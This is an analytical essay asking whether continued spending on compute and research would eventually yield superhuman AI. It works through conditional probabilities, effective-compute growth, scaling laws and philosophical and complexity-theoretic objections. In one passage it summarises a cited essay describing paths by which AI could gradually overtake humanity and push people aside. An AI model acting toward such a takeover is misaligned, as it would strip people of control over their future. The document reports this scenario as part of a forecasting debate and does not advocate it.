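# Would Continued Spending on Compute and Research Eventually Produce Superhuman AI?

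## What the claim says, and what "sustained spending" means

Superhuman AI is a set of AI systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. Nobody has built it. A handful of companies are trying to, and their spending on computers and research has risen several-fold a year. Forecasts of when they might succeed differ by decades. Some people therefore name no date and claim only that superhuman AI will probably arrive eventually if spending on research and compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running AI) continues.

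This is a claim about a conditional probability. Let S stand for "someone eventually builds superhuman AI" and C for "the spending continues". The claim is that P(S | C), the probability of S given C, is high. A flat prediction that superhuman AI is coming is a claim about P(S), which depends on more:

P(S) = P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 90% chance if the spending continues and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and gives the spending a 60% chance of continuing. Then P(S | C) is 90% and P(S) is 66%. News of a financial crash or an international ban would lower P(S) but not P(S | C). Proponents often include such a condition in their predictions. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that researchers will turn from each obstacle to the next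 unless humanity forbids the work.

The claim has no deadline. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked how AI forecasters revised their published views. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. A forecaster can make both revisions without changing their mind about whether superhuman AI will eventually arrive. Because a disappointing year can't refute a claim with no deadline, the case for it has to rest on evidence about mechanisms and limits.

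In *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), the research group AI Impacts splits the unconditional question into steps, arguing that superhuman AI is physically possible, that people could feasibly make it, and that somebody will. The group rates the conclusion very likely but is relatively uncertain about one late step, the incentive to build, because social or legal consequences could cancel the rewards. Assuming continued spending removes much of that doubt, since people who keep paying presumably still have an incentive, and leaves mostly the question of feasibility.

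Investors fund AI because it keeps improving, so most possible futures with fifty more years of heavy spending are ones in which AI kept improving. That selection alone raises P(S | C), which makes the claim partly true by construction. The version worth testing is a harder one, in which spending continues whatever the results, and the question is what it would achieve.

### How much "superhuman" covers

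The definition above comes from AI Impacts. "Together" means that no single program has to do everything, so a theorem prover, a robot controller and a chatbot count jointly. Most of the difficulty is in "virtually all". Machines already surpass people at some tasks, including chess and Go, so the open question is whether they can do so at nearly all of them.

Looser definitions are common. FutureSearch's covers most purely cognitive labor, which excludes surgery and house wiring, so it doesn't require good robots. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Such a system could still do worse than a competent specialist in every field. The paper's definition of "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is far stricter. An ASI would reliably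 outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. A person could reasonably think that continued spending is nearly certain to produce AGI but has only about even odds of producing ASI.

Small differences in wording can change the forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Although this milestone is nearly the same as the first, their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later.

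Grace and colleagues could not account for the gap, but one of their possible explanations bears directly on the conditional claim. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so some respondents to the question about occupations may have allowed for wars or collapses. If so, part of the 69-year gap reflects the difference between P(S | C) and P(S). Both questions also included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, which some respondents may not have followed when they thought about whole occupations.

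### From money to capability

Much of the money goes to specialized chips and the data centers that house them. The chips' arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers use these operations to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output.

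Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The compute for this stage is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. The best way to use more compute is to increase both at about the same rate, so a developer with a hundred times as much compute would train a model about ten times larger on about ten times as much text.

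The measure of success in pretraining is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.50 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, 2.00, is the loss. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.10 would have a loss of 1.77. Perplexity puts the loss on another scale by raising e to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity is 7.4, so its uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely words.

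Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, relate the predictor's loss to compute, model size and data. Developers can use them to plan a large run with some confidence about the loss it will reach.

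Later training improves models considerably in ways that the loss does not measure. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for successful outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Developers can also improve a finished model's results with inference compute, which lets the model reason at length or make many attempts before it answers.

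These additions can have a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives a broader estimate for reasoning models whose developers publish the parameters. With pretraining loss held fixed, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). So a stall in pretraining loss would slow progress but would not by itself end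 it.

Research spending works instead through algorithmic progress, which is any improvement in methods or data that gives the same performance for less compute. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for roughly half a million dollars. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress across the field is about 3× a year, and cite other work that found 6×.

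Effective compute combines these into one number by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, investment in hardware grows about 2.5×, and algorithms contribute 3×. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10× a year. Every factor is uncertain, and the errors multiply. With 6× for algorithms, the product would be 22.5. Effective compute is also an input, not a measure of ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress in ability.

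### Three ways to sustain spending

"If spending continues" can mean that the world spends a constant amount each year after inflation, that it spends a constant share of economic output, or that its spending keeps growing at a constant rate, as it has lately. People who make the claim seldom specify which they mean, though the difference is large.

The table uses the three factors above to show how long a millionfold gain in effective compute would take under each reading. The millionfold figure is arbitrary, since nobody knows how much effective compute superhuman AI requires. The row for a constant share assumes the economy grows 3% a year.

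| Reading of "sustained" | Spending, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | ×2.5 | ×11 | 6 |
| Constant share of output | ×1.03 | ×4.6 | 9 |
| Constant amount | ×1 | ×4.5 | 9 |
| Constant amount, and algorithmic progress stops | ×1 | ×1.5 | 34 |

The choice seems to matter little at first, because flat spending adds only three years. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if investment doesn't grow, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

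The weak point is the assumption that algorithms and chips would keep improving at the old rates on a flat budget. Those rates come from a period when budgets were growing. Epoch AI sets out three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insight, ideas that work only at large scale, and experiments that themselves use compute. If insight is the main source, flat spending might do little harm. If scale and experiments matter more, algorithmic progress would slow along with growth in compute, and the bottom row would be closer to the truth. Cheaper chips also depend on research that has needed ever more people. If hardware improved by 1.5× a year for only ten more years and algorithms did not improve, the total gain would be 58-fold, and a goal that required a million-fold gain would stay permanently out of reach.

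The record of recent progress most directly supports the reading on which spending keeps growing at a constant rate, but that growth cannot last. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of data, puts Anthropic's spending on compute at close to $40 billion a year, growing 4× a year, against 3× for OpenAI. Four more years at that pace would bring Anthropic alone to about $10 trillion a year, and six would take it past the present output of the whole world. On this reading, "eventually" means "before the growth has to stop". A trend line that runs to 2030 may be good evidence about those years but poor evidence about what steady budgets would achieve by 2100.

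Spending a constant share of output is close to spending a constant amount for the first few decades, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. But AI could speed up the economy. Epoch AI describes simple growth models in which machines that can replace workers push growth above 30% a year. Spending a constant share would then mean doubling the amount in under three years, and the spending would partly pay for its own expansion. This faster growth begins only once AI can do much of the work in the economy, so it can't help AI reach that point.

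### How the claim could be false

There are four main ways for superhuman AI never to arrive although the money keeps flowing.

1. The goal is impossible, or possible in nature and beyond deliberate human construction. Most of the argument here is theoretical and starts from the existence of human brains.
2. Present methods level off below the goal. Systems that learn mainly from human writing may, for example, be unable to form new concepts of their own, a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues discuss as the "abstraction barrier".
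3. Inputs run out first. Candidates are good text, chips, electricity and, if spending has to keep growing, money.
4. Research stops yielding. Later discoveries usually take more effort than earlier ones. Developers may also lose the means to tell better systems from worse ones once no person can check the work.

Superhuman AI being impossible is the only obstacle that would defeat the claim by itself. If present methods stop improving, part of the budget still funds the search for other methods. If text or chips run short, researchers may find ways to use the available supply more efficiently. So if superhuman AI is possible, the claim depends largely on whether research keeps producing advances, and the three readings of "sustained" differ most on this point.

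Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, but it would not count against this claim. The claim assumes that spending continues, so if governments stop the work, the claim goes untested. A cap on new abilities is harder to classify, because companies could still spend heavily on running the models they already have. It therefore makes sense to count only spending aimed at more capable systems.

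In December 2026, AI systems fall short of "virtually all tasks" and remain weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. But they have proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, and Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

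## Arguments from theory: is it possible, and does what is possible get built?

The only way to prove by experiment that superhuman AI is possible is to build it, so for now the evidence is mostly argument. The case in favor starts from the human brain, which already does most of what developers want a machine to do. The case against includes several arguments that machines will never reach superhuman ability, one of them in the form of a mathematical proof.

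### Brains as an existence proof

AI Impacts sets out its case in ten steps, starting with the existence of human brains. Brains are physical objects with human-level intelligence, so the laws of physics allow such objects. The group adds that no single brain can do every task as well as the best person at it. If a brain has room for only one career, a machine that could do every career might need far more storage than a brain and cost far more. The group therefore uses the whole population as its existence proof, because humanity together can do any task as well as the person best at it, and one more task costs only that person's labor.

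AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that brains are close to the best that physics allows, although people do reach the limit on some tasks. They can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no machine could choose lunch from a menu much better than they do. Other tasks, such as winning at Go, leave a lot of room for improvement, and even where a machine couldn't do a task better, it could do it faster or more cheaply. The group says it has not seen a careful count of how many tasks leave room for improvement.

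Machines also have advantages over brains, which evolved when energy was scarce and birth limited the size of the head. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of meters a second, while light travels at 300 million. Fast components don't guarantee good thinking, though, and ease of copying is probably a more important advantage than speed. Every new surgeon needs years of training, but a developer can train a system once and run as many copies as there are chips for. AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is very likely physically possible.

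All this assumes that the brain works mechanically. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines that assumption in what he calls the emulation argument. The argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to approximate its behavior, and that the simulation would be a human-level AI. Some philosophers reject the argument because they think minds do more than compute. J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and concluded that people surpass any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary computer, so if brains use special quantum processes, engineers could build devices that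 use them too.

That answer leaves superhuman AI possible but somewhat weakens the claim that continued spending would eventually produce it. Today's spending goes to ordinary digital chips, which would be the wrong kind of machine if Penrose were right.

John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, and defining superhuman AI by the tasks it can do avoids it too. Another possible objection is that something nonphysical, which nobody could reproduce, helps to steer the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't think the question is entirely settled. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual response that people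 understand little of how the brain's hundreds of trillions of synapses work together, but that not understanding a complicated machine is no evidence that anything nonphysical drives it.

### From possible to feasible

Some physically possible things are too hard for people to achieve. AI Impacts gives the example of recreating the exact configuration of water that Niagara Falls had over the last ten minutes. That configuration is possible, because it just occurred, but people may never be able to reproduce it. Its other example is a hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string of digits. Computing the string is quick, but finding an input that produces a given string can take more guesses than any computer could ever make.

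AI Impacts gives two reasons why something physically possible may still be too hard to make. A description such as "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" may be too hard to turn into usable instructions, or the instructions may require impossible precision because tiny errors soon make the copy diverge from the original. Neither problem seems to apply to superhuman AI, so the group treats physical possibility as strong evidence of feasibility. It cautions, however, that people's ability to make human brains by having children does not show that they can make anything else as intelligent.

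Two differences between these examples and AI support the group's judgment. A copy of the waterfall has to match one exact arrangement of water, whereas a vast number of possible systems would count as superhuman AI. A language model's loss also falls gradually, so developers can use it to check whether a change has helped, whereas a wrong guess at a hash function's input gives no information about how to improve the next guess. But the loss measures how well the model predicts text, so a steady fall doesn't guarantee that developers can reach every ability this way.

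Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Critics can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. The existence of humans doesn't easily refute this reply, because anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Evolution shows that a blind process can reach human-level intelligence, but we can learn little from it about how much searching this normally takes.

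The best evidence that superhuman AI is feasible may be the AI that already exists. AI Impacts argued in 2022 that machines could already recognize images and write human-like language at some level of quality, and that it would be surprising if getting the rest of the way required methods so different as to be impossible. The group called this weak support. The support is stronger now that AI systems can translate very large programs and settle open conjectures.

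### From human level to superhuman

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has three premises: there will be "AI", at least as intelligent as an average person; AI will lead to "AI+", more intelligent than any person; and AI+ will lead to "AI++", as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and qualifies all three with "absent defeaters".

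In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had left the three kinds of AI undefined in a talk presenting this argument. He also described "absent defeaters" as an exception for anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument nearly empty. The published paper defines all three terms and limits defeaters to whatever keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have to create other intelligent systems. Examples are disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. The argument could still turn out to be wrong, because a basic inability to build AI does not count as a defeater.

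Assuming continued spending rules out much the same obstacles as this clause. The important exception is a shortage of resources, which Chalmers counts as a possible defeater, though he concedes in a footnote that the line between lacking resources and lacking the capacity is blurry. If superhuman AI would cost a thousand times the world's annual output, Chalmers could say that people have the capacity to build it but that circumstances defeat it. The conditional claim specifies a budget, so under that claim the same case counts as a failure to produce superhuman AI.

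The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a good candidate because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Developers now rely on machine learning, so this part of the argument fits how AI is being developed fairly well. It would fit brain emulation poorly, because a better emulation is only a more accurate copy of the same brain.

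The step to AI++ requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportional gain in the ability to design the next system. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability levels off about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom overcomes the case for skepticism.

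The conditional claim could be true even if this criticism is right, because it requires neither a rapid explosion nor anything like AI++. Since machines already surpass people at some tasks, the claim depends mostly on Chalmers's first premise. In 2010 he gave that premise a probability somewhat above one half for this century. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

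### Does continued effort reach whatever is possible?

AI Impacts argues that if superhuman AI is feasible, people will have a strong incentive to build it. Superhuman AI could do most human work better or more cheaply, so it should be worth at least as much as the global labor market. Its creators would probably capture a substantial part of that value, as sellers of other software do. The group doubts this step because creators might face legal or social penalties. Even without those penalties, a large reward doesn't make a hard problem solvable. A cure for aging would also be worth a fortune, but no one has found one.

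*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. Nobody has to aim at a particular capability. As instruments and general knowledge improve, a route that was once hopeless may become so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

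Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never produce it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues. The assumption of continued spending on more capable AI largely rules out the second case. Skeptics who doubt that such spending would eventually produce superhuman AI have the first case in mind, and Bostrom offers no argument that rules it out for AI.

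History can't easily test the conjecture either. It fits every technology that people have obtained, and also every one they have sought without success, since those may still come. Extra time also adds less to the chance of success than it seems to if the hazard rate (the chance of success in the next period, given none so far) keeps falling.

The conjecture does help explain why someone might feel confident about the outcome but have no idea of the date. Bostrom compares the future to a journey in which we may not be able to predict where a traveler will be after one hour, but can predict that she will have arrived after five. *Why did you pick this setup?*, another essay from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, applies similar reasoning to AI. It describes different ways AI could overtake humanity, including one without any breakthrough, in which AI slowly spreads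 through the economy until coordinated systems could push people aside. According to the essay, any particular guess about the path is likely to be wrong, but the paths can all end in humanity's loss of control. That outcome requires much more than superhuman AI alone.

Critics object that this reverses the normal pattern, in which forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend. But scientists can say more about the climate in 2100 than about the weather on a given day two months from now, because they understand the balance of energy that sets the average. Bostrom's traveler is similarly predictable because the road exists and someone knows how long it is. If she were crossing unmapped country, a forecast for the fifth hour would be no better than one for the first. So the endpoint argument is sound when there is independent reason to think that the paths converge. For superhuman AI,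 the reason would have to be that it is feasible and that developers will keep trying different methods until one works. The argument shows why uncertainty about the path need not matter, but it adds no evidence that superhuman AI is feasible.

### Arguments that machines cannot get there

The most ambitious argument on the other side comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could do it in principle. But they set out to prove that nobody can find such a machine by learning from data, because the task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

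They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behavior and free use of any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, A, that fits in the available memory and behaves in a human-like way. The standard is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. The program passes if

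P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 2 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. That margin, ε(n), may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of a situation's description. Dr. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, because the same kind of limit applies to its chance of finding a passing program.

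The proof links this task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some program of limited size predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could feed it the examples, have it produce several programs, and test the best of them on fresh examples. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, then almost certainly no perfect program exists. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

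Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behavior even approximately. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. If they are right, no affordable budget would be enough to build human-like AI.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the mistake lies in what the proof assumes about the data. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a task in which the data come from human behavior, but the proof requires the learning method to cope with any data that a fast program could generate. Human behavior is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. A method could learn such patterns and still fail on the strange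 data in Hirahara's puzzle.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behavior" in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although computers have done it well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that every fast learning method fails on some data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Other data can still be easy to learn, just as many individual logic puzzles are easy even when the class they belong to is intractable in general.

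Repairing the proof would be difficult. Someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically, then show that no learning method has built-in tendencies that happen to suit it, as the design of some neural networks suits images. They might instead look for some part of human behavior that is unlearnable, such as the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. But a system could match people at useful work without predicting that output. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown mathematically that human behavior is learnable.

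The criticism seems decisive against the proof, and there are other reasons to doubt its conclusion. Writing is a form of human behavior, and language models predict the next token of human text far better than chance, which is enough to meet Dr. Ingenia's standard. That standard also concerns imitation, but superhuman AI has to do tasks as well as people do, and it may do them in ways that no person would, as chess programs do. Complexity theory is also an awkward tool for this question. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that its results mainly describe how fully general solutions behave as problems grow without limit, and that they set few practical bounds on what an AI or a person can do.

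Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If a physical process on Earth produced creatures with language, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either something enormously unlikely happened or intractable-looking problems are easier than nearly all experts believe. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks that no physical process can efficiently produce human-level language. It has less force against the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which concerns learning from behavioral data, and it can't rule out that humans are the product of extraordinary luck.

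In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer can equal human intelligence. They describe human intelligence as a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. They say nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer reproduce it, because it keeps changing and depends on its surroundings at every point.

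An obvious objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that people often build things they can't model. Engineers built the internet, and developers train language models without understanding their inner workings. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, fitted to samples, and that a constantly changing system never yields representative samples. That is a good reason for caution about using AI to predict wars or a particular person's behavior, but it doesn't show that a computer can't do a person's work. A chess program can beat the world champion without modeling the champion's brain. The argument would succeed only if performing human tasks required reproducing the system that performs them now, which Landgrebe and Smith would need to show separately.

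*A third transition in science?* (2023) makes a related argument that general AI is impossible. Organisms keep finding new uses for the things around them, and nobody can list all these uses in advance. According to the paper, mathematics based on set theory can't handle possibilities that no one can list, so organisms can't be universal computers. The paper concedes that a formal proof of its central claim is unlikely, since the proof would have to use set theory to show that set theory doesn't apply. Also, even if nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, it doesn't follow that a computer can't think of a new one.

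Guerzhoy sorts skeptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they propose. In some, the limit is that human-level language is beyond any computer, or would take too long to compute. In others, it is that language models can't represent what they would need to. A surprising number turn out to be about learning. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works, and that language models have none. A large enough neural network could represent such a model in principle, so the dispute is over whether the network can learn it from text. If LeCun is right, present methods will level off, but developers with money left could add video or robots, or try a new design.

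### Tasks with little room above people

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines can far surpass people in games such as chess but think relatively few real-world tasks are like that. In many other tasks, they argue, some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and skilled people already perform close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

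Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Across many such elections, a perfect forecaster who has to name the winner will be right 70% of the time, and so will a good analyst who recognizes the favorite. More intelligence could not raise that rate. A better forecaster could still give more accurate probabilities, but only until they matched the true ones.

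But the limit depends on what the forecaster can find out. A system that reads every local newspaper and compares thousands of past elections may make a better estimate than an analyst who has a week, because it could predict some of what looks like chance to the analyst. So people are close to the limit only if more information and calculation would barely improve their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that this is true of elections, but it has to be tested for each task.

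Even if they are right, the conditional claim still holds. Matching people is enough on most tasks, and a machine that equals the best forecasters at a thousandth of the cost would still be a major change. But their argument does make the stricter definitions harder to meet. A system can outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts only on problems where those experts leave a lot of room for improvement. Many problems in mathematics and engineering probably qualify, but predicting the winner of a close election may not.

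### Possible at what price?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a human-level intelligence need not cost much to operate, but finding a design for one could. Evolution is the only search that has ever succeeded, and it took at least about 3.5 billion years, the age Bostrom gives for the oldest undisputed fossils. Developers have large advantages over evolution, because they can plan, copy what works, and train on the writings of people who are already intelligent. Theoretical arguments can't establish whether those advantages make the search affordable for a company, or even for the whole world economy. The amount of searching evolution did on Earth isn't a safe upper limit on what developers would need, since Earth may have been unusually lucky.

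The arguments therefore make a good case that superhuman AI is possible, but a much weaker case that any particular budget will produce it. Estimating the cost of further gains in ability requires measurements, and the most controlled ones come from training similar models with different amounts of compute.

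## Controlled experiments: what more compute buys

Companies usually train a new model with more compute than the last one, but they also use different data and better methods, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much the extra compute contributed. Researchers measure that with scaling experiments. They choose one design, usually the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They train dozens or hundreds of versions that differ only in the number of parameters and the amount of text, measure the loss of each, and fit a scaling law to the results. In the best studies, they then train a larger model to check the law's prediction.

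### Two laws of pretraining

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89. This pattern held while compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same.

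Kaplan and colleagues also wrongly concluded from the experiment that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly used their compute to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. A model too small for its budget can't represent all the patterns in its training text, and one too large uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough text. Loss is therefore lowest at an intermediate size,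 which is the best size for that budget. As the budget increased, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at nearly the same rate.

Chinchilla, a model trained to test this result, used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, and the final loss is lowest when this schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and took their figures for shorter training from models partway through it. Those losses were higher than they needed to be, so the estimated trade-off between model size and the amount of training text was wrong. Most of their models were also much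 smaller than those in the later study, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters. The error misdirected several very expensive projects, but the main finding that more compute lowers the loss by a predictable amount still held.

### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The 2022 estimates are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

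For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the model penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16. Before rounding, they add up to about 0.25, which gives a predicted loss of 1.94. The 0.25 is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

To see how fast it shrinks, start with the cost of training. Each token takes about six floating-point operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model means less text. At the best compromise, moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative of L to zero while holding ND at C/6 gives

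aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio, so they must shrink at the same rate as compute grows. If N grows as C^x, then D grows as C^(1−x), and equal rates require ax = b(1 − x). The solution is x = b/(a + b). Both penalties then shrink as C to the power −ab/(a + b), and so does their sum:

L − E = K / C^(ab/(a+b))

where K is a constant. With the 2022 exponents, ab/(a + b) is 0.0952/0.62, or 0.154. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154) times as much compute, which is about 90 times.

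That figure is probably too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, lacked the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph. The 2022 constants fitted these points badly. One reason was that the original estimate of b, 0.2849, had been rounded to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set. The other was that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team confirmed. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

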